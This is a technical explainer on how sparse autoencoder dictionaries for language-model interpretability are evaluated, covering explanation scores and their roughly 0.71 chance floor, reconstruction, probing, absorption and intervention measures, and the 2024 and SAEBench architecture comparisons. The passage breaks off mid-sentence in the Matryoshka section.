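# Automated interpretability scores and other measures of sparse dictionary quality

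## Sparse dictionaries, explanation scores and the other quality measures

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks the internal activations of a language model into many simpler parts. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, train SAEs hoping that a person can name each part. For example, one part might respond to French text and another to the names of rivers. The full set of parts is called a dictionary, and each part is called a latent.

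Researchers use proxy measures to judge a dictionary because nobody knows a language model's "true features" (Chanin, 2026, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*). A common proxy is the explanation score, also called the autointerp score. One language model writes a description of a latent, and a second model uses the description to predict where the latent fires. The dictionary's score is the average success of these predictions over many latents.

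A dictionary whose latents are easy to describe could still reconstruct the activations badly or spread a concept like "this person is a nurse" over fifty latents. The explanation score is easy to compute and seems to capture what people want, but it doesn't measure either failing. Researchers measure those failings separately, and experiments from 2024 to 2026 compared the explanation score with these other measures. Understanding those experiments requires a few equations and a fair number of definitions.

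### From activations to latents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for every token, called the activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that appears in much of this research, the vector has 2,304 entries. These are hard to interpret individually because a single entry tends to respond to many unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is that the model needs far more concepts than the vector has entries, so it represents each concept as a direction, a pattern spread over many entries, and the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as each token involves only a few concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) relies on that assumption to separate the directions.

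Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark suite that later comparisons rely on heavily, write the standard SAE as two steps. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list $h$ of latent values, most of them zero. The decoder turns that list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

$W_E$ and $W_D$ are matrices of learned weights, and $b_E$ and $b_D$ are learned offsets. Each latent has one row of $W_E$, which determines when it fires, and one column of $W_D$, its decoder direction. Suppose one latent's row multiplied by $x$ gives 3.1, and its offset in $b_E$ is −2.4. The sum is 0.7. ReLU keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the latent fires with strength 0.7 and adds 0.7 times its decoder direction to the reconstruction. If the product were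 2.0, the sum would be −0.4 and the latent would not fire.

Training adjusts all the weights to minimise a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latent values, which pushes most of them to zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. The decoder columns have a fixed length of one because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking every latent value and lengthening the columns to compensate.

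A dictionary's width is the number of latents it contains. Its L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, so a low L0 means a sparse dictionary. With a width of 16,384 and an L0 of 80, about one latent in 200 is active on average. The loss penalises the sum of the latents' values instead of L0 because a count changes in whole-number steps, which leaves no gradient to train on.

A higher L0 makes reconstruction easier, so comparing two dictionaries with different L0 values can mislead. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training every method at several sparsities, with L0 between 20 and 200, alongside directly comparable baselines. They also argue that measuring reconstruction is not enough, because an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 could reconstruct perfectly by giving each activation its own latent, yet researchers would learn nothing from it.

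Most new architectures keep this skeleton and change one piece of it:

- ReLU is the standard form above.
- Gated SAEs use one path to determine whether a latent fires and a second to set how strongly, so that the sparsity penalty no longer drags down the strength.
- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and sets any value below the threshold to zero.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest latent values on each token and zeroes the rest, which fixes L0 at $k$.
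- BatchTopK makes the same cut across a whole batch of tokens, so a complicated token can have more than $k$ active latents and a simple one fewer.
- Matryoshka SAEs change the loss. A small first group of latents must reconstruct the activation by itself, then a larger group that contains it, and so on up to the full width. The aim is to keep general concepts in the early latents.
- P-annealing also changes the loss: the penalty starts as the sum of the values and moves during training towards something closer to L0.

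### The explanation score, step by step

The describe-then-test method goes back to 2023, when Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 explain individual neurons of the older model GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, carried it over to SAE latents and proposed a simple test called detection, in which the judge only sorts whole passages into those that activate the latent and those that do not. SAEBench runs a close relative of detection, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as both explainer and judge. The benchmark paper gives the outline, and Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, who ran the procedure on 90 dictionaries, spell out the details:

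1. The program runs the language model over two million tokens of text and records where the latents fire. It samples 1,000 latents and skips dead ones, which never fire.
2. For each latent it cuts out windows of 21 tokens. Some sit around the latent's strongest activations. Others come from a weighted draw, in which a position's chance of selection is proportional to the activation there, so that weaker firings turn up too. A last group comes from random positions.
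3. The explainer receives 15 windows, 10 of the strongest and 5 weighted, with the activating tokens in brackets. It writes a short description of when the latent fires.
4. The judge receives the description and 14 new windows, shuffled and without brackets: 10 random, 2 from the strongest activations and 2 weighted. It returns the numbers of the windows that it expects to activate the latent, or "None".
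5. A window counts as activating if the latent exceeds 1% of its recorded maximum anywhere inside it. The latent's score is the share of the 14 windows that the judge sorted correctly.

The dictionary's score is the mean over its latents, so it doesn't show how much the latents vary. If half of the latents score 14 out of 14 and the other half score 10 out of 14, the dictionary gets 0.857, the same as a dictionary in which every latent scores 12 out of 14. But the first dictionary has 500 latents with perfect scores and 500 whose descriptions may be worthless, a difference that matters a lot to a researcher who wants to use particular latents.

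To illustrate the scoring, suppose a latent fires on the name of a month inside a full date, such as "12 March 1994", and more weakly on the word "week" in a timetable. The explainer sees mostly dates and writes "names of months". Both of the top windows contain dates, as does one of the two weighted windows ("3 October 2001"), and the judge correctly marks all three as activating. In the other weighted window, the latent fires weakly on "week", and the judge misses it. Nine of the ten random windows have nothing to do with the calendar, and the judge leaves them unmarked. The tenth contains "we moved in June", with no day or year. The latent doesn't fire there, but the judge marks the window as activating because it fits the description. The judge is right on 3 of the 4 activating windows and 9 of the 10 random ones, so the score is 12 out of 14, or 0.857.

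The window with "June" was an unlikely draw, since a random stretch of 21 tokens seldom names a month. In a more typical draw, all ten random windows would have been easy, and the description would have scored 13 out of 14, or 0.93, despite being plainly too broad. EleutherAI, the research group behind several of these scoring methods, points out that randomly sampled counterexamples are generally a weak signal for precision. The problem is worse for more specific latents, because the near misses that would expose a loose description are rarer in random text.

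### The floor at 0.71

Now replace the judge with one that ignores the description and always answers "None". If the latent is silent in all ten random windows, this judge is right about those ten and wrong about the other four:

$$\frac{10}{14} \approx 0.714$$

This figure is calculated from the published method, not quoted from any of these papers. Karvonen and colleagues give the mix of 10, 2 and 2 windows and use plain accuracy as the score, and Wang and colleagues confirm that "None" is an allowed answer. No other blind strategy does better under these conditions. Flipping a coin for each window would average 0.50, and picking four windows at random would average 0.59.

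Under the 1% rule, a random window can count as activating, which changes the calculation. How often this happens depends on the dictionary's width and L0. In a dictionary with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 125, the average latent fires on about 0.76% of tokens. If firings were independent, about 15% of 21-token windows would contain at least one, or 1.5 of the ten random windows, and the score of the judge that always answers "None" would drop to 0.61. Real firings cluster in particular documents, and a few latents account for much of the firing, so the true score should lie between 0.61 and 0.71. Under the same assumptions, in a very dense dictionary with an L0 of 820, two thirds of the random windows would contain a firing, and always answering "None" would score only about 0.24. Part of sparse dictionaries' advantage on this score could therefore come from the makeup of the test rather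 than from clearer latents.

Chanin built a dictionary with random weights, tuned its threshold to give an L0 of about 125 at a width of 16,384, and scored it on 200 latents. It scored 0.694, close to the score calculated for a judge with no useful information. The trained dictionary scored 0.790 under the same reduced settings.

The usable part of the scale runs from the floor of 0.714 to 1, so a score of 0.80 is less than a third of the way up. In Chanin's full-length runs, four widely used public dictionaries, trained on three different language models, scored between 0.82 and 0.87, or roughly 37% to 54% of the way from the floor to 1. The best and worst of them differ by 0.048. Sorting one more of the 14 windows correctly adds 0.071 to a latent's score, so the judge sorted on average about two thirds of a window more per latent correctly for the best dictionary than for the worst.

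Other ways of scoring descriptions do not share this floor. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scores detection itself by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen activating passage gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen non-activating one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The paper also describes three variants of the test.

Bills and colleagues score descriptions by simulation. The judge predicts the latent's activation on every token from the description alone, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, where 0 is chance level.

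Fuzzing shows the judge a passage with some tokens highlighted, and the judge must say whether the highlighted tokens match the description. The version on the *eleuther_fuzz* page of Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents and their scores, averages the true positive rate and the true negative rate. A judge that always says no would get 0.5. The invented month latent would get 0.825, the average of 3/4 and 9/10, if SAEBench scored it this way.

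Purity, by contrast, measures whether a latent's largest activations fall on passages that match its description. A scoring model rates natural passages from 0 to 2 for how well they match, and a latent that also activates strongly on unrelated passages scores lower.

The "autointerp scores" in two papers can therefore be different quantities. From here on, "explanation score" means the SAEBench version unless otherwise specified.

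### Reconstruction and known concepts

Loss recovered tests whether the reconstruction keeps what the language model needs. The experimenter replaces the activation $x$ with $\hat{x}$ in the middle of the model's computation and measures how well the model still predicts the next token:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace the activation. If these losses are 3.0, 3.2 and 11.0, the score is (3.2 − 11.0)/(3.0 − 11.0), or 0.975. Scores tend to cluster near 1 because zeroing a whole layer raises the loss so much that even a mediocre reconstruction looks good by comparison.

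Sparse probing starts from concepts that people have labelled, such as a person's profession or the language of a document. For each concept, the experimenter finds the $k$ latents whose average activation differs most between texts with the label and texts without it, then trains a simple classifier on those latents alone. High accuracy at $k = 1$ means a single latent carries the concept. SAEBench uses 35 such tasks from five datasets. A later variant called sae-probes, which Chanin also audits, uses 113 datasets and tunes the classifier more carefully.

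Absorption occurs when a more specific latent takes over part of a general latent's role. The *SAEBench* web article (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), published ahead of the paper, gives the example of one latent for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". Every "short" starts with S, so the dictionary can use one fewer active latent on that word by adding the S direction to the "short" latent and leaving the general latent silent. The general latent then fires on nearly all words that start with S, but skips a few that a reader could not predict from its description. The benchmark measures how much of a known first-letter direction has leaked in this way into latents other than the main ones. It reports one minus that amount, so higher is better.

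Sparse probing, like the explanation score, depends only on the encoder, because it uses the latent values $h$ but not the decoder weights $W_D$. Loss recovered depends on both the encoder and the decoder, as does the absorption measure, which multiplies latent values by decoder directions.

### Measures that change something

The remaining tests intervene. They switch latents off, swap their values or add their directions, and then look at the effect.

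Huang and colleagues introduced RAVEL, a test based on facts about entities, in 2024. An evaluator copies a selected subset of the SAE's latent values for "Tokyo" onto "Paris", decodes the result and puts it back into the model. If the subset encodes only the country, the model should now place Paris in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak the language" with French. A cause score measures how often the targeted attribute changes as intended, an isolation score measures how often the other attributes stay the same, and the benchmark averages the two.

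Spurious correlation removal (SCR) begins with a deliberately bad classifier. The experimenter trains it to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so that it picks up gender along with profession. Next comes the deletion (setting to zero) of the latents most strongly tied to gender, followed by a test on a balanced set:

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

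Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy before the deletion, $A_{\text{abl}}$ its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. If these are 0.60, 0.74 and 0.95, the deletion closed 40% of the gap.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes, with one classifier, or probe, per profession. The experimenter deletes the latents tied to dentists, measures how far the dentist probe's accuracy falls, and subtracts the average fall of the other probes. If the dentist probe falls 12 points and the others fall 2 on average, the score is 0.10. Both SCR and TPP depend on how many latents are deleted. Karvonen and colleagues try sizes from 5 to 500 and use 20 for their main results, reasoning that a person could still inspect that many by hand.

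SAEBench also includes an unlearning intervention. It sets latents linked to hazardous biology to negative values and measures how far the model's accuracy on questions about that subject falls while its other knowledge stays intact.

Steering is the use that many people have in mind when they call a latent useful. To steer with latent $f$, the experimenter adds its decoder direction $v_f$ to the activation while the model writes:

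$$x^{\text{steer}} = x + (\alpha\, m_f)\, v_f$$

The scale $m_f$ is typically the latent's maximum activation, and $\alpha$ is a tunable strength. Wang and colleagues score the resulting text with AxBench, a steering benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025. A judge gives marks of 0, 1 or 2 for whether the concept appears, whether the text still follows the instruction, and whether it reads fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three marks, so a weak mark lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. For example, marks of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, and marks of 2, 2 and 0 give 0, so a latent gets no credit for adding its concept if the text is no longer fluent.

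Steering adds a latent's decoder direction to the model, but the explanation score doesn't use that direction. A description can therefore be exactly right about the text that activates a latent without telling us what steering with it will do. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) raises the same limitation for explanation scoring in general, since predicting activations tests correlation and can miss a latent's causal effects. High explanation scores and effective steering could still plausibly go together, because a latent that cleanly isolates one concept should be both easy to describe and effective for steering, but how often they do has to be measured.

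### Comparing two rankings

These measures have different scales and different amounts of noise, and Karvonen and colleagues argue against merging them into one number, because any choice of weights would be arbitrary. Researchers who want to know whether two measures agree usually compare the orderings that they produce. Take four invented dictionaries:

| Dictionary | Explanation score | Rank | Steering score | Rank |
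|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.87 | 1 | 0.15 | 2 |
| B | 0.85 | 2 | 0.18 | 1 |
| C | 0.84 | 3 | 0.11 | 4 |
| D | 0.82 | 4 | 0.13 | 3 |

Wang and colleagues use Kendall's tau, which compares dictionaries in pairs. Four dictionaries make six pairs. The two measures give the same order for four of them (A and C, A and D, B and C, B and D) and opposite orders for the other two (A and B, C and D). Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs. Here it is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. A version called tau-b corrects for ties. When there are no ties, the share of pairs in agreement is (1 + tau)/2, so a tau of 0.30 means that the two measures agree on which dictionary is better in 65% of pairs, compared with an expected 50% for unrelated measures.

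Spearman's rho, which Chanin uses, works from the rank differences $d$ between the two columns:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Every dictionary in the table moves by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4, and with $n = 4$ rho is 1 − 24/60, or 0.6. Tau for the same data is 0.33, so a tau from one paper isn't directly comparable with a rho from another. A single large move also affects rho more than tau, because rho squares the differences. If the steering order were D, A, B, C, with the worst-explained dictionary steering best, tau would be 0 and rho −0.2.

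Both coefficients run from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, and neither is very informative when computed on only a few dictionaries. Four dictionaries have 24 possible orderings, and 9 of those give a tau of 0.33 or higher, so two unrelated measures would agree at least as well as those in the table more than a third of the time. Wang and colleagues rank 30 dictionaries on each of three language models, which gives 435 pairs per model.

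## The architecture comparisons of 2024: better reconstruction, similar explanation scores

In 2024 several teams proposed replacements for the standard ReLU dictionary, arguing mainly that each new design gave better reconstruction at the same L0. Because the improvement could have come from latents that nobody can interpret, the teams also checked interpretability with human raters, language-model judges or both. They mostly reported that the new designs were about as interpretable as their rivals. Larger tests have since superseded these comparisons, notably the benchmark in which Karvonen and colleagues evaluated seven architectures on eight measures. The similar scores in 2024 could mean that the dictionaries were equally interpretable, or that the samples were too small to show a difference.

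### Reconstruction at equal L0

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) compared Gated and standard dictionaries on three language models. In one pair, trained on layer 12 of the open model Pythia-2.8B, the two dictionaries had almost the same L0 (52.8 for Gated, 52.1 for standard), but the Gated one recovered 98.2% of the loss and the standard one 96.3%. The Gated reconstruction raised the model's loss from 1.970 to 2.126, about half the increase from the standard one, which raised it to 2.287. The Gated dictionary also had fewer latents, 32,768 against 49,152, because the experimenters had made the standard dictionaries 50% wider to compensate for Gated ones taking more compute to train.

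Three months later, *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) reported that, at a given L0, JumpReLU dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 9B reconstruct activations better than Gated ones and at least as well as TopK ones.

### What the human raters found

Researchers can attach a dictionary at several sites in a model. Attention layers move information between tokens, MLP layers process each token separately, and both add their outputs to a running total, the residual stream. For the Gated study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues sampled latents at all three sites, in five layers of Pythia-2.8B and four layers of Gemma-7B. Five people rated 150 latents from Pythia, and seven rated 192 from Gemma. The raters saw the latents in random order, without knowing which kind of dictionary each came from. They looked mainly at each latent's strongest activations and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or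 "No" to whether it was interpretable. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of the paper, reports that all the raters were authors or colleagues with experience of interpreting latents.

The team counted "No" as 0, "Maybe" as 1 and "Yes" as 2. They paired each Gated latent with a standard one from the same model, layer and site, judged by the same rater, which gave 171 pairs. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The intervals for the individual models both include zero (−0.07 to 0.33 for Pythia and −0.04 to 0.29 for Gemma). The team concluded that Gated latents are at least comparable to standard ones.

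The breakdown by site is less even:

| Site | Pairs | Mean difference (Gated minus standard) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs | 57 | 0.40 | 0.18 to 0.63 |
| Attention outputs | 57 | 0.05 | −0.16 to 0.26 |
| Residual stream | 57 | −0.07 | −0.28 to 0.12 |
| All sites | 171 | 0.13 | 0 to 0.26 |

The MLP result has a p-value of 0.003, which is still below 0.01 after multiplying by three to correct for testing three sites. The overall finding of similar scores therefore probably averages a real advantage at the MLP site with little or no advantage at the other two.

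The JumpReLU study used a similar design on Gemma 2 9B but left out the standard ReLU dictionary, so it can't confirm the MLP result. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took 81 Gated, TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries from the same three sites in three layers, choosing those with an L0 closest to 20, 75 and 150. Five raters each judged one latent from every dictionary, giving 405 ratings, or 135 per architecture. The three architectures received similar shares of "Yes", "Maybe" and "No", given the 95% binomial intervals. Five latents per dictionary were enough to compare architectures but gave almost no information about individual dictionaries.

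### How small a difference could the ratings detect?

The published interval for the Gated study is enough for a rough answer. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate, and this one extends 0.13, so the standard error is about 0.079. Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the direction that they tested. The true gap must then be at least

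$$(1.645 + 0.842) \times 0.079 \approx 0.20$$

where 0.842 is the number of standard errors that corresponds to the 80% chance. The conference version labels the same interval 95% in a figure caption and 90% in the text. If 95% is right, the smallest detectable gap is about 0.16.

A gap of 0.20 on this scale is not small. Suppose raters call 60% of a standard dictionary's latents interpretable, 20% maybe and 20% not, for a mean of 1.4. Raising the mean to 1.6 would be equivalent to making half of the uninterpretable latents fully interpretable. Many researchers would welcome an improvement half that size, but the study would usually have missed it. Even if the true gap were the observed 0.13, a repeat of the study would have only about an even chance of detecting it. Reliably detecting a gap of 0.10 would take roughly 660 pairs, almost four times as many as the study used. These estimates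 assume that the pairs are independent, which is optimistic because the team found weak evidence that raters differed in their judgements.

The JumpReLU ratings were no more sensitive. If about half the latents in each architecture are rated "Yes", a two-sided test with 135 ratings per architecture has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 17 percentage points.

The interval for the Gated ratings makes it unlikely that Gated latents were noticeably less interpretable overall, and a new architecture that already reconstructs better only needs to avoid being worse. The ratings are much weaker evidence that the two kinds of dictionary are equally interpretable.

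### What the language-model judges found

Language models can rate far more latents than people can. In the automated part of the JumpReLU study, Google's Gemini Flash wrote and tested descriptions for 1,000 latents in each of 154 dictionaries. The test was simulation, as in the work of Bills and colleagues, in which a model predicts a latent's activations from its description and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that the mean score was higher for JumpReLU than for Gated dictionaries by a small but notable amount, and that scores varied much more within each architecture than between them. A dictionary with random weights scored markedly worse, though still above zero.

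Each architecture contributed about 51,000 latents. Because a correlation lies between −1 and 1, sampling latents adds a standard error of at most 0.0044 to each architecture's mean, so the result is better described as a small difference than as no difference. The importance of that difference is harder to judge. Gemini Flash simulated activations on the same passages it had used to write the descriptions, without seeing the true values again, so the score doesn't test whether a description applies to new text. The comparison also pooled dictionaries with very different L0 values.

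A mean score over latents can also hide a problem that matters in practice. JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries contain more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated ones do, and these latents tend to be less interpretable. They make up less than 0.06% of a dictionary with 131,072 latents, or at most 78, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain fewer than one on average. But if there were 78, they would account for at least 7.8 of the active latents on an average token. The mean score would hardly change if they were all meaningless, but someone reading the active latents on a passage would see them repeatedly.

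Anthropic's interpretability team ran its own comparison in August 2024, on six SAE variants trained on a medium-sized model, with Claude 3 Haiku as the judge. A typical dictionary had about 260,000 latents. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes two tests, and neither involves a written description:

- In the contrastive test, a language model writes two nearly identical sentences, only one of which involves a given concept, such as photosynthesis or sarcasm. The judge sees passages that activate a latent and must say which of the two sentences activates it too.
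- In the sort test, the judge sees the strongest examples for two latents and a further passage, and must say which latent that passage is more likely to activate.

Random guessing would score 50% on both tests. The newer variants all did better than the standard ReLU dictionary but scored close to one another. Anthropic warned against reading much into the remaining differences, because the tests were probably not precise enough to separate the variants, and asked readers to treat the whole post like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

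Two features of the design make the win over the standard dictionary harder to interpret. First, because the team had a strong prior that lower training loss (reconstruction error plus sparsity penalty) means better latents, it kept three of many candidate metrics that improved along with this loss when it made standard dictionaries wider or trained them for longer. This is a sensible way to discard noisy metrics, but it also makes the remaining ones more likely to agree with reconstruction. Second, the team compared the variants at equal reconstruction error, where a better architecture needs fewer active latents. Part of the advantage could therefore come from greater sparsity, and might shrink in a comparison at equal L0.

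### Four measures on the same dictionaries

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) went further than the other teams by varying width and L0 systematically and applying several measures to the same TopK dictionaries. Most of these results come from layer 8 of GPT-2 small, where the activation has 768 entries.

Downstream loss is $H^* - H_{\text{orig}}$, the increase in loss that loss recovered rescales. The team disliked loss recovered as a summary, and its largest dictionary, with 16 million latents for GPT-4, shows why. It recovered 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 running on the dictionary's reconstructions predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

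Probe loss is measured on 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying sentiment or a person's occupation. For each task, the experimenters fit a separate simple classifier to each latent and keep the best result.

The third measure describes latents with short token patterns instead of sentences. A program trims a passage that activates the latent to the shortest ending that still activates it, then puts wildcards where the exact token doesn't matter. Recall is the share of the latent's firings that the patterns match, and precision is the share of pattern matches on which the latent fires. Gao and colleagues wanted both because the simulation score of Bills and colleagues depends mostly on recall. For example, one latent fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a description that covered every "stop" still scored highly. Checking precision with GPT-4 as the simulator would have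 been too expensive.

Ablation sparsity asks how widely a latent affects the model's output. The experimenters delete one active latent and record the change $\delta$ in the score of every possible next token, over 16 positions. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and $T = 16$, they compute

$$\frac{1}{VT}\left(\frac{\lVert \delta \rVert_1}{\lVert \delta \rVert_2}\right)^2$$

If the deletion changes $m$ of the $VT$ scores equally and leaves the rest unchanged, the result is $m/VT$, so a lower value means a more focused effect. The value was between 10% and 14% for latents and 60% for single entries of the activation.

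| Measure | Greater width | Higher L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream loss | Better | Better |
| Probe loss | Better | Better, then worse by 512 |
| Token-pattern explanations | Better | Worse, apart from very dense dictionaries |
| Ablation sparsity | Better | Better, then worse at 512 |

The measures generally agree about width but disagree about L0. Choosing a dictionary for its simple descriptions favours a low L0, while choosing one for finding known concepts favours a higher L0. Some of the decline in explanations as L0 rises may reflect the method's limits, since token patterns can express only very simple rules and latents in denser dictionaries may respond to context that a few tokens can't capture. The measures also disagreed about layers. Earlier layers were easier to describe with token patterns, while later ones did better on probing and ablation sparsity.

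At an L0 of 512, close to the 768 entries of the activation, the trends no longer hold because many latents fire on a large share of tokens. A dictionary with 2,048 latents at this L0 even looks easy to explain, since a pattern that matches almost everything will usually make correct predictions for a latent that fires almost everywhere. That high score is an artefact of measuring whether a latent fires but not how strongly.

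The team also combined description and reconstruction in one test. It replaced each latent's real values with those predicted from its token patterns, decoded the result and measured the model's loss. Wider dictionaries with a lower L0 did best. Sparser dictionaries reconstruct less accurately, but the descriptions capture more of what they reconstruct.

The architecture results fit Anthropic's. The new TopK dictionaries did better on explanations than standard ReLU dictionaries of the same width and similar L0, with over 1.5 times the recall on token patterns and at least 0.9 times the precision. They also generally did better on probing.

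Gao and colleagues also computed automated explanation scores, using a method that predates SAEBench, on 400 random latents from each GPT-2 dictionary. They found it hard to see any trend with width or L0, though the scores did somewhat distinguish the very dense dictionaries. Comparing two dictionaries with 400 latents each gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a fifth of the standard deviation across latents. Noise, which later studies measured directly by rescoring the same dictionaries, could therefore easily have hidden smaller effects. Still, the other measures showed clear trends across the same widths and L0s.

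## SAEBench: seven architectures on eight measures

The 2024 comparisons used different language models, widths and tests, so their results were hard to compare with one another. Karvonen and colleagues trained seven architectures under the same conditions and ran the same eight measures on all of them. In this larger test, some dictionaries with similar explanation scores differed a great deal on other measures.

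### How the benchmark works

The seven architectures are ReLU, Gated, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, P-annealing and Matryoshka. SAEBench trained each at widths of 4k, 16k and 65k, with six target L0 values from 20 to 640, on both layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, for a total of 252 dictionaries. It trained them all on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. The Matryoshka dictionaries use the BatchTopK rule to pick the active latents, so a plain BatchTopK dictionary is the natural comparison.

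Only the three architectures with a TopK rule let the experimenter set L0 directly. The other four use a penalty whose strength only influences L0, so L0 sometimes misses the target. The benchmark's actual values run from 20 to about 1,000, while researchers typically use 20 to 200.

The eight measures are loss recovered, the explanation score, absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and unlearning. On one consumer graphics card, computing the explanation score for a 16k dictionary takes about nine minutes, and RAVEL takes about 45. All eight together take just under two hours, after two and a half hours of preparation that can be reused for later dictionaries.

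SAEBench also scores Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of JumpReLU dictionaries, at widths from 16k to 1M on three layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. These dictionaries extend the results on width, but they can't be compared directly with the other architectures because Google trained them on different data and for longer.

### Which measures separate the architectures

The main comparison uses the 65k dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B. Karvonen and colleagues plot the scores by architecture instead of tabulating them, but they describe the order on most measures. For the explanation score, the clearest description is in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Matryoshka design and compares it with the benchmark's other six architectures.

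| Measure | Result at the usual L0 |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Below an L0 of 100: BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing, ReLU |
| Explanation score | Matryoshka about level with BatchTopK and above many of the others |
| Absorption | Matryoshka far ahead, ReLU last |
| SCR | Matryoshka far ahead, ReLU last |
| RAVEL | Matryoshka first, ReLU last |
| TPP | Matryoshka first, ReLU last |
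| Sparse probing | Matryoshka first or nearly first, all within a narrow range |
| Unlearning | ReLU comparable to the rest |

Matryoshka leads on five of the eight measures, although the benchmark's web article calls it only "near best" on sparse probing. Its lead is largest on absorption and SCR, at 30–40% according to Karvonen and colleagues. Chanin later found SCR and TPP unreliable at their standard settings, so its lead on absorption and RAVEL is better evidence for Matryoshka than the total of five.

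Without Matryoshka and ReLU, there is much less to see. Karvonen and colleagues found it often difficult to tell the other five apart on the benchmark's measures, even though their designers had mostly aimed to improve reconstruction. *AbsTopK* (2025), which proposes another variant, gives figures for two of these five on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They come from separate experiments, but they give an idea of the scale (higher is better throughout):

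| Measure | TopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| SCR | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| TPP | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| RAVEL | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Sparse probing | 0.71 | 0.73 |

None of the differences exceeds 0.02. Most of the designs that researchers compared in 2024 are also close on other measures, so their similar explanation scores may have been partly correct. The explanation score also does not separate Matryoshka from BatchTopK, which is more informative because those two do differ.

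Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a high rank on other measures either. Gated dictionaries recover more of the loss than P-annealing ones but consistently do worse on absorption. ReLU dictionaries have the worst reconstruction, yet at a width of 65k and an L0 above 200 they are the best in the suite at sparse probing with a single latent.

Some of these rankings depend on details that have little to do with architecture. In the benchmark's first release, in December 2024, ReLU dictionaries had less absorption than the newer designs. After the team improved its ReLU training, the ReLU dictionaries had the most. Karvonen and colleagues believe the earlier result came from a high share of dead latents. A latent that never fires can't take over part of another latent's role, so a badly trained dictionary could score well on this measure.

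Matryoshka's advantage on SCR also depends on the language model, and it disappears on Pythia-160M. SAEBench suggests that such a small model may represent professions and demographic traits too weakly for the test to work. This is plausible, but Matryoshka's strongest results in the benchmark still come from one layer of one model.

### What the nested loss changes

The Matryoshka loss adds up the reconstruction errors of the nested groups. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of group sizes, the loss is

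$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

plus a small auxiliary term of the kind that TopK dictionaries use against dead latents. Bussmann and colleagues used groups of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents.

An invented example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the activation for the word "short" is $s + t$, where $s$ is the direction for "starts with S", $t$ is the direction specific to the word, and the two are perpendicular unit vectors. In an ordinary dictionary, absorption does not increase reconstruction error, because a "short" latent pointing along $s + t$ reproduces the activation by itself.

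Now suppose the S latent is in the first group and the "short" latent is in the second. If the S latent doesn't fire, the first group contributes nothing, and its squared error is $\lVert s + t \rVert^2 = 2$. If the S latent fires, the first group's error is only $\lVert t \rVert^2 = 1$. The second group can reach zero error either way, so absorption now raises the loss from 1 to 2. This creates an incentive to use an extra active latent on "short".

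The effect on real dictionaries is large. At a width of 65k and an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues report:

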